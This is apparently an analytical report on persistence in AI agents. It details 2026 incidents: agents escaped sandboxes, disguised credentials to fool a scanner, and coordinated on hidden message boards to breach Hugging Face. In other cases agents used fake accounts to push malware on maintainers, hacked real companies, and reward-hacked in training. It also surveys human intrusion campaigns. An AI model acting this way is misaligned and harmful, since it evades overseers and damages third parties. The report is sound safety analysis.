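The probabilities are invented, but a small difference in how well summaries keep each instruction is enough to make the worst combination the most likely one.

Suppose an assistant is asked to book a venue without paying a deposit. If it forgets both the task and the restriction, it stops or does something else, and the user soon notices that there is no booking. If it forgets only the restriction, it pays the deposit and reports success, so the user has little reason to check. Forgetting everything can still do harm halfway through a delicate job, such as moving a database, but the agent at least has no reason to keep pursuing the goal.

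An agent that has forgotten a restriction is more likely to violate it if it remembers which attempts failed. Suppose there are ten routes the agent could try, of which two are forbidden and the other eight don't work. If it never repeats a failed route, it will try a forbidden one by its ninth attempt. If it also forgets its failures, it might try the same useless route all week. Improving carry-over memory could therefore increase risk if it preserves failures better than rules.

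The harness can prevent this kind of forgetting by repeating the restrictions in the context at every turn, or it can block the forbidden actions so that compliance doesn't depend on the agent's memory. Repeating a rule won't help if the agent reads it and ignores it. The agent in Kapoor's study ignored some explicit rules as well as much of its budget, so a reminder might not have been enough.

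## What happened in 2026 when agents did not give up?

In several tests and research projects in 2026, agents kept working after the permitted route had failed and went on to act against computers or people outside their tasks. These incidents are evidence that persistence is a separate risk factor if an equally skilled agent that stopped earlier would not have caused them. Most happened without the safeguards developers put around their public products, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary users' agents misbehave.

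### An hour spent on a forbidden upload

The OpenAI model that posted its training technique to a public contest had been told to post its results only to a workplace chat channel. The contest's rules called for results to be posted on GitHub, a public website for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, blocked the upload. According to OpenAI, the model spent an hour looking for a way around the block, found a weakness in the sandbox and posted the results. Earlier models, which OpenAI calls "less persistent", found no weakness and gave up on that part of the job.

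If the search needed an hour, the same model with a ten-minute limit would not have made the upload. But the newer model was probably also more skilled, and OpenAI doesn't say how long the earlier models tried. An earlier model might have searched all day and found nothing. OpenAI could separate the effects of persistence and skill by giving the new model less time and telling the earlier ones to continue, as Kang and colleagues did.

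In another case, the same model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential and wrote openly that it was doing so to get around the scanner. The important behavior was treating a refusal as an obstacle and trying a different route, which took little endurance.

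### Six days in July

The most serious incident began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a known software flaw, which it must use to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the tasks in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

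The agents' methods dated from May, when one agent in a training run needed a missing file. It asked for the file by leaving a note in an internal service that agents used to download software. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, which turned the service into a message board. By late May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet, and in late June they took administrator control of it. Their traffic crashed it on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. By the next day, agents had a new board and were online again.

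| Date | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| July 8 | Started a new message board, which more than 50 agents joined within hours |
| July 9 | Got past a second set of controls on outgoing traffic |
| July 10 | Found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them |
| July 11 | Ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 12 | Gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers |
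| July 13 | Entered private code repositories and changed one of them |

Wiping the board didn't erase everything the agents had learned. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack while the first board existed. It thinks that rewarding improvised communication during training probably made the idea of a second board more obvious. Some of what the agents carried over may therefore have been stored in the model itself rather than in an outside record.

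OpenAI's slow response also helped the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. A team had noticed the first message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, an alarm led staff to the ExploitGym test, but they advised that it could continue. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until July 20, a week after the last of these actions.

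The agents continued their campaign even after being noticed several times. A firmer response in June might have prevented the July attack, no matter how persistent the agents were.

### Tasks that no model had solved

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some unsolved tasks may only have been very hard, but ExploitGym's creators had speculated that a few might be impossible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A real flaw in a program doesn't always give an attacker a way in, and the people who write such tasks can't always tell whether it does.

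OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one of four patterns that contributed to the incident. The other three were reward hacking (earning the reward for a task without doing it as intended), unauthorized communication, and agents adopting one another's goals.

Impossible tasks make the inclination to continue more important because they remove the most common reason to stop, which is success. Suppose that in each hour an agent has a 1% chance of breaking out of its permitted scope, and some chance of giving up. On a solvable task, it also has a 20% chance of finishing. The chance that it eventually breaks out, if nothing else ends the run, is then as follows:

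| Task | Gives up with 10% chance per hour | Gives up with 1% chance per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | 3% | 5% |
| Impossible | 9% | 50% |

The rates are invented, but they show how the two factors combine. Making the agent more persistent hardly affects the risk on the solvable task, because the agent usually finishes first. On the impossible task, the same change raises the risk more than fivefold, even though the agent's skill stays the same.

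OpenAI also gave its agents different amounts of reasoning, in some cases far more than its products allow. Agents with higher reasoning effort were more likely to join the message board. This result fits the example, since a longer run offers more chances to break out, but it doesn't show whether agents also became more willing to break rules as they went on. More reasoning can also make a model more capable, so even this comparison doesn't hold skill fixed.

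The agents persisted partly because of a mistake. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking in. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring system would also check how they got the flag. Many therefore spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they got the flag. An equally skilled agent that had submitted its flag and stopped would still have cheated on the test, but it would have got the same score without attacking anyone.

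### A few coordinators and many followers

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched had used the main message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

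Many of the 700 needed little persistence of their own. Of 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined quickly. By then, other agents had found the credentials and a first weakness. One long-running agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and nearly a third of a random sample of agents had received work that originated with it.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but would give the others useful information. Even if an attempt failed and ended the volunteer's run, it could improve the next agent's chances. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little of their budget left.

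Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. The incident is therefore weak evidence about the endurance of individual agents, but better evidence about persistence in a group, where hundreds of short efforts can add up to one long campaign.

The relay seems to have depended on some agents that stayed, although new agents could still have picked up the work from the board if every agent had stopped after a few hours. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on July 12, after many runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified. The loss of the coordinators may not be the only reason, since the attack had also produced little that helped with the scorer.

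The agents' work could also outlast them. On July 19, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software service. This did not require anyone to maintain access in the meantime.

Some agents read the board, reasoned that the activity was unethical and left, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent had the skill to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because it doubted that it had permission. A second agent, which had no authority to give permission, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued.

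### A model trained to persist

The Hugging Face incident also allows a rough comparison between two models that OpenAI describes as comparable in scale. Agents running an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, did most of the breaking in and spreading. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. They repeated a break-in that other agents had worked out, and they copied some private data.

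One would expect this if persistence were the main difference, but the models also differed in other ways. Models of similar size can differ in skill, and training for teamwork would also help a model organize a joint attack. A fair comparison would have to account for how many agents of each model had the chance to take part.

The research model's training had also rewarded shortcuts. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the test to access the original, copied it and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface had no way to set one. It explored its environment until it found a way to take control of the machine and change the time. This kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs used to produce the model.

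A model that has succeeded by searching for loopholes has learned that a blocked route is often worth investigating. This may make it look persistent, so the effects of persistence and learned cheating are hard to separate.

Anthropic tried to reproduce the attack in a simplified simulation. The task had no honest solution, and other agents had left notes on how to attack Hugging Face. Anthropic made the weaknesses easy to exploit, so the test measured willingness more than skill. None of eight production models attacked. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack attacked in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 never did.

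That is closer to a comparison at equal skill than anything in OpenAI's account, and it suggests that inclination was the deciding factor. But the inclination was a willingness to cheat. Anthropic's simulation gives no reason to think that a very persistent agent that stayed within the rules would have attacked.

### Thirty-four hours on the open internet

AISI's incident occurred from July 25 to 28, while AISI was comparing two cyber ranges. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, which had open internet access and no filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

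In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 apparently mistook a public software project for part of its task. It proposed a change containing malicious code, emailed the project's maintainers under invented names and created a second account to support the proposal. The run lasted about 34.5 hours, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report reproduced in Willison (2026).

A member of the public warned that the code was malware. The agent denied it and used its second account to post what looked like an independent review. It also replaced the code with a new variant and claimed to have corrected an accident, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports. A human maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence that the agents' actions caused real-world harm.

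An agent that gave up at the first objection would still have made the malicious proposal, but not the later attempts to rescue it. Persistence therefore explains how long the deception lasted better than how it began. The later attempts failed because the maintainer had no reason to become less careful with each one. If anything, the public warning made them harder.

AISI lists the agent's persistence first among the contributing factors. A second factor was an error in the instructions, which in some runs led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its scope. But agents also went out of scope in runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended, so this can happen even when the task is possible. A hard task may look much the same as an impossible one to an agent that keeps failing.

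The conditions made misbehavior easy. According to the legal news service Out-Law, AISI had not told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. Willison found it entirely unsurprising that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. But the models ran under the same conditions, so the conditions do not explain why unsanctioned actions occurred in 21% of the runs with Mythos 5 and 3% of those with GPT-5.6 Sol.

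Even that comparison is uncertain, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol had reused another agent's credentials in outside testing. Some of the 10 runs might have stayed within bounds if an earlier agent had left nothing behind.

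### How late the harm came

Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own, covering seven runs in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. All came from exercises in which an agent had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a flag. The agent was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In each run, one agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours, so cooperation can't explain the results as it can at Hugging Face.

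Anthropic's diagnosis is partly biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other part is what Anthropic calls recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. Recklessness is close to persistence as defined here, but it also includes giving too little weight to the harm.

Anthropic's timelines for three of the incidents show how far into each run the break-ins happened. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, and the table shows the most aggressive one.

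| Model | Actions in the run | Earlier turning point | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1,881 | Chose its plan by action 69 | Published malicious software at around action 1,400 |
| Internal research model | 1,329 | Found its target gone at action 486 | Began breaking into other systems at around action 772 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2,074 | Attacked only the permitted target until action 1,807 | Began attacking a real company at around action 1,816 |

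A limit of 700 actions would have prevented the main harm in all three runs without changing the models' skill. This is the most direct evidence from 2026 that persistence can determine whether an agent causes harm. It doesn't show that long runs usually cause harm. Anthropic found the first three incidents, which covered six runs, by searching about 141,000 transcripts where it believed the model could have reached the internet. That is about one run in 23,500, although many of the others may have been much shorter.

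Persistence contributed differently in each case. Mythos 5 chose early on to publish a malicious software package and wait for its target to install it. It spent most of the run getting an account on the public site that hosts such packages. The model tried many email providers, looked for a phone number and briefly tried to get money to pay for one. Checks on new accounts can slow a persistent agent without stopping it, but an agent that gave up after a few rejections would not have got an account. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, probably all belonging to security companies checking it for malware. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter the company's database.

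The internal research model was still working when the machine it was supposed to attack shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then searched for the machine on the internet and broke into someone else's system. An agent that had finished or given up within a day would not have had to choose what to do once its target was gone.

After about 1,800 actions against the permitted target, Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It was attacking that company within about 20 actions, so it needed endurance only to reach the opportunity. All four Opus 4.7 runs made this mistake, so repeating the run did not protect against an error the model was prone to make.

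The long run may also have affected the model's judgment. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the original run in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real, while the original model had clearly identified only 1% as signs of the real internet during the run. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the copies were asked directly and the original was not.

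In a second experiment, Anthropic stopped the transcript at many points and again asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model chose its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. The risk per action may therefore rise during a run, as the agent becomes more committed to its plan. But the experiment covered only one transcript, and the rate recovered to around 30% after the model summarized its earlier work for the second time.

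METR is to investigate all four incidents under an agreement that gives it access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. AISI also planned a review with METR. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's August risk report, so it is not an independent check of the transcripts.

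### Agents that tried to stop

Two of Anthropic's four incidents involved a model that stopped or tried to stop. The internal research model eventually recognized the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and ended its attack. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed down within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

How reassuring that is depends on whether each decision to continue is independent of the last. If the model had a separate 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If the same reasoning kept leading to the same decision, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

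The model was much more likely to stop when it had an approved way to do so. Anthropic edited the instructions to say that the model could end the task with a command, without penalty, if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. In replays that started when its target disappeared, the model abandoned the task every time, within four turns. In replays that started later, when it was already debating whether the internet was real, it abandoned the task within ten turns 40% of the time.

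The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which accidentally made its target unreachable. It recognized that it could no longer complete the task and tried to abort, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to abort seven more times, and between attempts it broke into an outside party's machine, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. It stopped only when its token budget ran out.

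The model in this incident was inclined to stop, but the harness kept it going. A better abort command might have prevented the harm without any change to the model. Still, the model didn't have to attack anyone just because it couldn't stop. It could have done nothing until its budget ran out, and an agent that looks for new targets because it can't quit is still reckless.

### The same skill under different instructions

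Changing an agent's instructions usually doesn't change its technical skill, so it can show how much of the agent's behavior depends on inclination. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products instead of the simpler prompts used in research. OpenAI's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, tells agents to stay within bounds.

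After OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt, the model could still break out but did so a hundredth as often. It had not become less skilled in the ordinary sense, so the result is strong evidence that skill alone didn't cause the incident. It is less clear that persistence did, because the new instructions might have made the agent stop sooner, or they might have let it work just as long while avoiding forbidden routes. The result also doesn't show whether the harness or the prompt mattered more, because OpenAI changed both at once.

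In Anthropic's replays, the wording and timing of instructions both mattered. With Opus 4.7, adding a notice that access to the real company's system was prohibited cut the share of replays in which the model engaged with the system from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading. A direct note from the operator cut the share to zero. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model had already identified the company as real and assumed it had permission.

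In replays with Mythos 5, a reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the harmful activity 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns since. Three turns is far too few for a summary to have dropped the reminder, so the model's own recent activity seems to have outweighed a rule that was still in its context. This is another way a long run can lose a restriction while keeping its goal.

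Differences between models also suggest that skill and restraint can improve together. In simulations of the flag exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Its successor Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in the comparison, did so in 33%. On tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking out of a sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to escape in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic attributes the improvement partly to better training, including tasks that reward a model for accepting failure. The rates may not apply to real systems, because the models may have recognized the simulations, and the newer models took harmful actions only after concluding that their surroundings were fake.

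Even a 100-fold reduction in each agent's chance of breaking out may not be enough when many agents run at once. If 10,000 agents each have an independent 1% chance of breaking out, about 100 will. If better instructions reduce that chance to 0.01%, the expected number falls to one, but there is still a 63% chance that at least one agent breaks out. If that agent can leave notes where the others will find them, they no longer have to discover the route themselves.

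## What do long human intrusion campaigns show about patience and skill?

The agents in the 2026 incidents kept going for hours or days, while some groups of human intruders have pursued the same targets for years. The human campaigns provide evidence about persistence over longer periods than any test of agents has covered, including what groups do after they are caught.

### APT1: an average stay of a year

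Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) describes a Chinese group that stole data from at least 141 organizations from 2006 onwards. Mandiant, a US company that investigates computer break-ins, identified the group as Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. In the 91 cases where investigators could date the last known activity, the group kept its access for 356 days on average. The longest stay was 1,764 days, almost five years. Many stays were probably longer, because evidence of an intruder's earliest activity tends to disappear.

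Getting in usually took little technical skill. APT1 emailed employees a malicious file or link, often in the name of a colleague. When one recipient replied that the message might not be legitimate, someone at APT1 answered within 20 minutes, "It's legit." Once inside, the intruders mostly stole passwords with tools anyone could download and explored the network with ordinary system commands.

APT1 put more work into its own software. It used backdoors, which are programs that let an intruder control a computer remotely, and Mandiant counted 42 families of them that did not seem to be publicly available. The group's programmers improved them for years, and one version from 2012 was developed from code written in 2008. APT1 usually installed several backdoors in each network, so removing one left others in place. In one case, an intruder came back once a week for four weeks and stole only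 the past week's email each time.

Routine work on this scale needs staff. Mandiant estimated that APT1 had dozens or even hundreds of operators, plus linguists, programmers, and people to manage its computers and finances. In January 2011, the group broke into at least 17 new organizations, probably while still stealing from many earlier victims.

The report set APT1 back by publishing more than 3,000 technical clues that defenders could use to spot the group. APT1 did very little for a few months, then attacked many of its earlier victims again with new tools, according to Help Net Security's *APT1 is back, attacks many of the initial U.S. corporate targets*. SiliconANGLE's *China's APT groups can't stop hacking US* (2014) reports that the group had resumed normal operations within 160 days. In May 2014 the United States charged five of the unit's officers, but they were in China, where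 American police couldn't arrest them.

Intruders often came back after a clean-up in those years. Converge Digest reports that in 2012 they attacked 38% of targets again once the original incident was over. Across all of Mandiant's cases that year, they tried more than a thousand times to get back into former victims' networks.

### Volt Typhoon: years of waiting and rebuilding

CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a warning from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, describes a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon. The group entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water companies, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a future crisis. It had kept its access to some of these networks for at least five years.

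The group usually got in through flaws in firewalls, routers and similar devices. It often used published attack code for known flaws, but it could also find and use zero-days, which are flaws with no fix yet. After that it relied mainly on stolen passwords and the victims' own administrative tools, so its activity looked much like normal work. Most of the time it did almost nothing. In one network, it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years, which kept its stolen passwords up to date. Keeping a foothold like this for years can take only a few hours of work.

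Volt Typhoon hid its traffic behind a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) made up mostly of old office and home routers. In December 2023 the FBI remotely removed the group's malware from hundreds of them. *KV-botnet*, from Black Lotus Labs at the internet carrier Lumen, describes how the operators responded by working for about 19 hours over four days. They tried to retake about 3,000 devices, including a third of all the NetGear ProSAFE firewalls in the world. Lumen blocked their servers, and by the end of January the main part of the botnet had stopped operating.

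The group's slower effort to rebuild worked better. The Justice Department (2024) had warned that the cleaned routers were still open to attack, and *China's Volt Typhoon rebuilds botnet in wake of takedown* (Computer Weekly, 2024) reports that the group was rebuilding nine months after the takedown. JDY, a part of the botnet that searches the internet for possible targets, had shrunk from about 1,500 devices to 650 by January 2024 but had more than 1,500 again by June 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reports. Defenders succeeded in the first few days, but they probably couldn't keep up the same pressure for two and a half years, and there was a large supply of outdated routers to hijack.

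Network separation limited at least one long intrusion. Volt Typhoon got into a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, through a year-old firewall flaw and stayed for more than 300 days. But the utility had separated its office network from the one that controls its equipment, and that separation kept the intruders out of the control network, according to MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack*.

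Other footholds may last indefinitely. In The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, the head of the industrial security company Dragos says investigators will never find some of the compromised sites, partly because many small water utilities will never have the means to look. Dragos has also identified a separate group that breaks into utilities and hands the access to Volt Typhoon. A campaign can therefore continue for years without requiring any one team to both break in and maintain access.

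### SolarWinds: rare skill, used slowly

The SolarWinds campaign required much more skill. SolarWinds is a Texas company whose software large organizations use to manage their networks. According to the US government, Russian foreign intelligence officers were inside the company's network by September 2019. In October they tested whether they could slip harmless code into its software without anyone noticing. They prepared a real backdoor in February 2020, and from March SolarWinds unknowingly sent it to as many as 18,000 customers in routine updates.

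The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation. The intruders then went deeper into the networks of only about a hundred companies and nine US agencies, less than 1% of the customers who had received it. Each additional break-in could have exposed the whole operation, so limiting the number protected the most valuable ones. The campaign was discovered in December 2020, after FireEye, a security company that was also a victim, investigated an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account.

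Even a group that can secretly alter another company's software may prefer to guess passwords when that is enough. In November 2023 the same group, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, got into Microsoft's corporate email by trying common passwords until one worked on an old test account. Microsoft discovered the intrusion in January 2024 and later reported that some of the group's password guessing had increased as much as tenfold in February.

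### Sandworm: four attacks on one country's grid

Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, attacked Ukraine's power grid at least four times between 2015 and 2022.

| Attack | Intruders inside since | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Spring 2015 | Opened circuit breakers by hand through the grid operators' own control software | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours |
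| December 2016 | Some months earlier | Malware that could send commands directly to grid equipment | Part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour |
| April 2022 | February 2022 or earlier | A new version of the 2016 malware | Defenders stopped the attack |
| October 2022 | June 2022 or earlier | Commands sent through control software already in use at a substation | A power cut during a wave of missile strikes |

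Investigators working with the US power industry judged that the 2015 attackers' greatest strength was their long study of the networks, which let them strike three companies at almost the same time. The 2016 malware was more advanced but caused a shorter power cut. One component, apparently meant to disable safety equipment, failed because of a programming mistake.

After its April 2022 attack failed, Sandworm had access to another target by June at the latest. In the October attack, it used the victim's own software instead of custom grid malware, a method that Mandiant thought might have taken as little as two months to develop. Sandworm had tried again with a new method, though different people in the unit may have carried out each attack.

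### Why the typical break-in looks short

In September 2025 Google reported that suspected Chinese intruders had planted a backdoor called BRICKSTORM in the networks of law firms, software companies and other businesses. They put it on devices that can't run standard monitoring software. In one case they installed a new copy after the victim started investigating, and set it to stay silent until a date several months away.

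Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives an average dwell time of 393 days for these intrusions. Many organizations keep activity logs for only 90 days, so when they found the backdoor, they often had no evidence of how the intruders got in. At least one intrusion began with a zero-day, but nobody knows how much skill most of the others required.

Dwell times this long are far from typical. The median across Mandiant's investigations in 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases in which North Koreans had taken remote IT jobs under false identities.

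A median is the middle value, so it would be the same whether the longest intrusions lasted six months or six years. It also counts every intrusion equally, although intruders spend many more days inside during a long one. Suppose 95 of every 100 intrusions last 14 days and the other five last 393 days. The median is 14 days, but the five long intrusions account for 1,965 of the 3,295 total days, so about 60% of the intruders present on any given day are long-term ones.

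A short dwell time isn't always a success for the defenders. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the break-in from the attackers, who have to announce themselves to get paid. The figures also leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered, some of which may be the longest.

### Rob Joyce's argument

In January 2016 Rob Joyce, who led the unit at the US National Security Agency that broke into foreign networks, gave a public talk about how to stop state hackers. He said persistence and focus would get them into most large networks without the zero-days many people thought they depended on, and that other routes were easier and less risky. His teams tried to know a network better than the people who ran it, then kept probing until something changed, such as an administrator opening a connection for a supplier over a weekend.

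A large network changes constantly, so repeated attempts can work even when the early ones all fail for the same reason. If an intruder has a 2% chance of finding a usable gap in any given week, watching for a year raises the chance to 65%.

Most of the campaigns fit Joyce's view of how intruders get in. APT1 relied on emails, Volt Typhoon often used known flaws, and Midnight Blizzard guessed a password. But zero-days may matter more now than they did in 2016. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that exploiting software flaws was the most common way in for the sixth year running, at 32% of intrusions. On average, attackers now start exploiting a flaw an estimated seven days before its fix is released. Kutscher still attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures, which is close to Joyce's position.

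Joyce had seen many more operations than outside researchers had, but his claim was a judgment from experience. He also had some reason to play down the importance of zero-days, because critics were accusing the NSA of keeping them secret instead of reporting them. And "focus" includes a good deal of skill, since learning a network better than its own administrators is difficult.

Stuxnet's makers could not have reached their target through persistence alone. The computers at the Iranian enrichment plant were not connected to the internet, and damaging the centrifuges required detailed knowledge of the equipment that controlled them. People without that knowledge would have achieved nothing in a thousand attempts. Stuxnet's makers were also persistent. Symantec, a security company, found signs that they had begun work by 2005 and had released an earlier version by 2007. Stuxnet doesn't refute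 Joyce, who was talking about large corporate networks, but it shows that his argument doesn't extend to every target.

Lapsus$ is a problem for the part of the argument about patience, because the group didn't need long campaigns. This loose group, whose members included teenagers, got into Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and other large companies in 2021 and 2022, often within days. Its members tricked help desks, paid insiders, bought stolen passwords and sent employees repeated login requests until somebody approved one. They needed no zero-days, as Joyce would have predicted, and their persistence consisted of many attempts in a short time.

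Lapsus$ also ended differently from APT1. British police arrested several suspects in March 2022. One teenager, on bail and without his laptop, broke into the video game company Rockstar from a hotel room that September. Police arrested him again, and the group's attacks largely stopped. He seems to have been as determined as anyone at APT1, but no government protected him.

### Why the known cases can mislead

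Researchers know only about campaigns that somebody discovered. Mandiant believed it had seen a small fraction of APT1's activity. The best-hidden campaigns may have lasted longer than any described here and required more skill, so the known cases could understate the importance of patience and skill.

Leaving out failed campaigns causes a different error. Suppose 900 patient intruders and 100 impatient ones attack similar networks, and 5% of each group succeed. Patience made no difference, but 45 of the 50 successful intruders were patient. Anyone who studied only the successes might conclude that patience helped. To correct this error, researchers would need to know how many patient intruders failed, which public records rarely include.

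The length of an intruder's stay is also a poor measure of persistence. It depends on how well the intruder hides, which is a skill, and on how closely defenders are looking. Littleton's intruders stayed for 300 days in a small utility with few resources for security. They might have lasted a week at a large bank with the same effort.

A state hacking group's persistence comes mostly from its organization. APT1's operators could take holidays, change jobs or get bored, and the work would continue because the unit had a budget, offices, records and new recruits. Its members also had little reason to fear arrest. These campaigns show what patient institutions can do, which may be quite different from what a patient individual or a single AI agent could do.

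### When people used AI agents

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, GTG-1002, that used its coding agent, Claude Code. Smith (2025), in *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’*, reports that a group Anthropic linked to the Chinese state attacked about 30 organizations. AI did 80 to 90% of the work, at times making several requests a second, but only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The agent sometimes invented passwords or claimed that public information was secret, so people had to check its results.

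GTG-1002's operators relied mainly on publicly available hacking tools, and they made the important decisions, such as when to move from exploring a network to attacking it. AI therefore added speed and labor more clearly than rare skill. If AI does 80 to 90% of the work and human hours are the only limit, the same staff can do five to ten times as much. They could use that capacity to attack more targets, as GTG-1002 mostly did, or to keep trying one target for longer.

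Some analysts doubted that this was typical. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, concluded that 2025 was not a breakout year for AI-driven cyber operations and that most uses of AI in malware were at an early stage. Kutscher also did not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

Both judgments predate most of the cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. The attackers in its hacking cases used ordinary Claude models, not the stronger Fable and Mythos models. The last column of the table is an interpretation, since nobody tested the same attackers without AI.

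| Operation | Who ran it | Reach | What AI added most clearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian espionage group | More than 20 organizations targeted | Renewed attempts |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group that included two students | About 50 organizations targeted | Carry-over memory and skill |
| GTG-50014 | Criminals with suspected links to the ShinyHunters group | Data from about 200 customers of one breached company | Speed |
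| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminal operation | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Speed |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking political activist | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets | Skill and labor |

GTG-20006 is the best example of AI supplying persistence. Anthropic's evidence about the group is consistent with public reports linking it to Midnight Blizzard, the group behind the SolarWinds attack. Security products normally slow such groups down, because once a product recognizes a piece of malware, somebody has to rewrite it. GTG-20006 had AI agents test its malware against security products, then modify and rebuild it until it was no longer detected. The group used the malware in live attacks only after it passed these tests.

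An attempt that fails in the attacker's own test doesn't alert the target, so the attacker can fail more often without being discovered. The group was already highly skilled, so AI mainly made trying again quicker and less tedious. Anthropic concludes that, "at least in theory", capable attackers could now get around detections faster than defenders can produce them.

GTG-10007 gave its agents a memory of target lists, stolen passwords, standing instructions and the state of each attack, so that a new session could continue where the last had stopped. Some of the work went on while the operators were away. Thirteen agents collected material from websites on a schedule, and others searched security products for unknown flaws. One of these searches found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

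Those searches also depended on skill, because the agents had to read complicated software, guess where it might be weak and write code to test each guess. Two of the operators were undergraduates, but at least one had been an intern at a security company, so they weren't complete beginners. It is hard to say how much of the success came from the agents' skill and how much from their ability to repeat the work day and night.

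Speed mattered most to the criminals linked to ShinyHunters, and patience played little part in two of their break-ins. In the first, they went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In the second, agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours. Defenders who take a day to respond to an alert would have been too late in the first case and nearly too late in the second.

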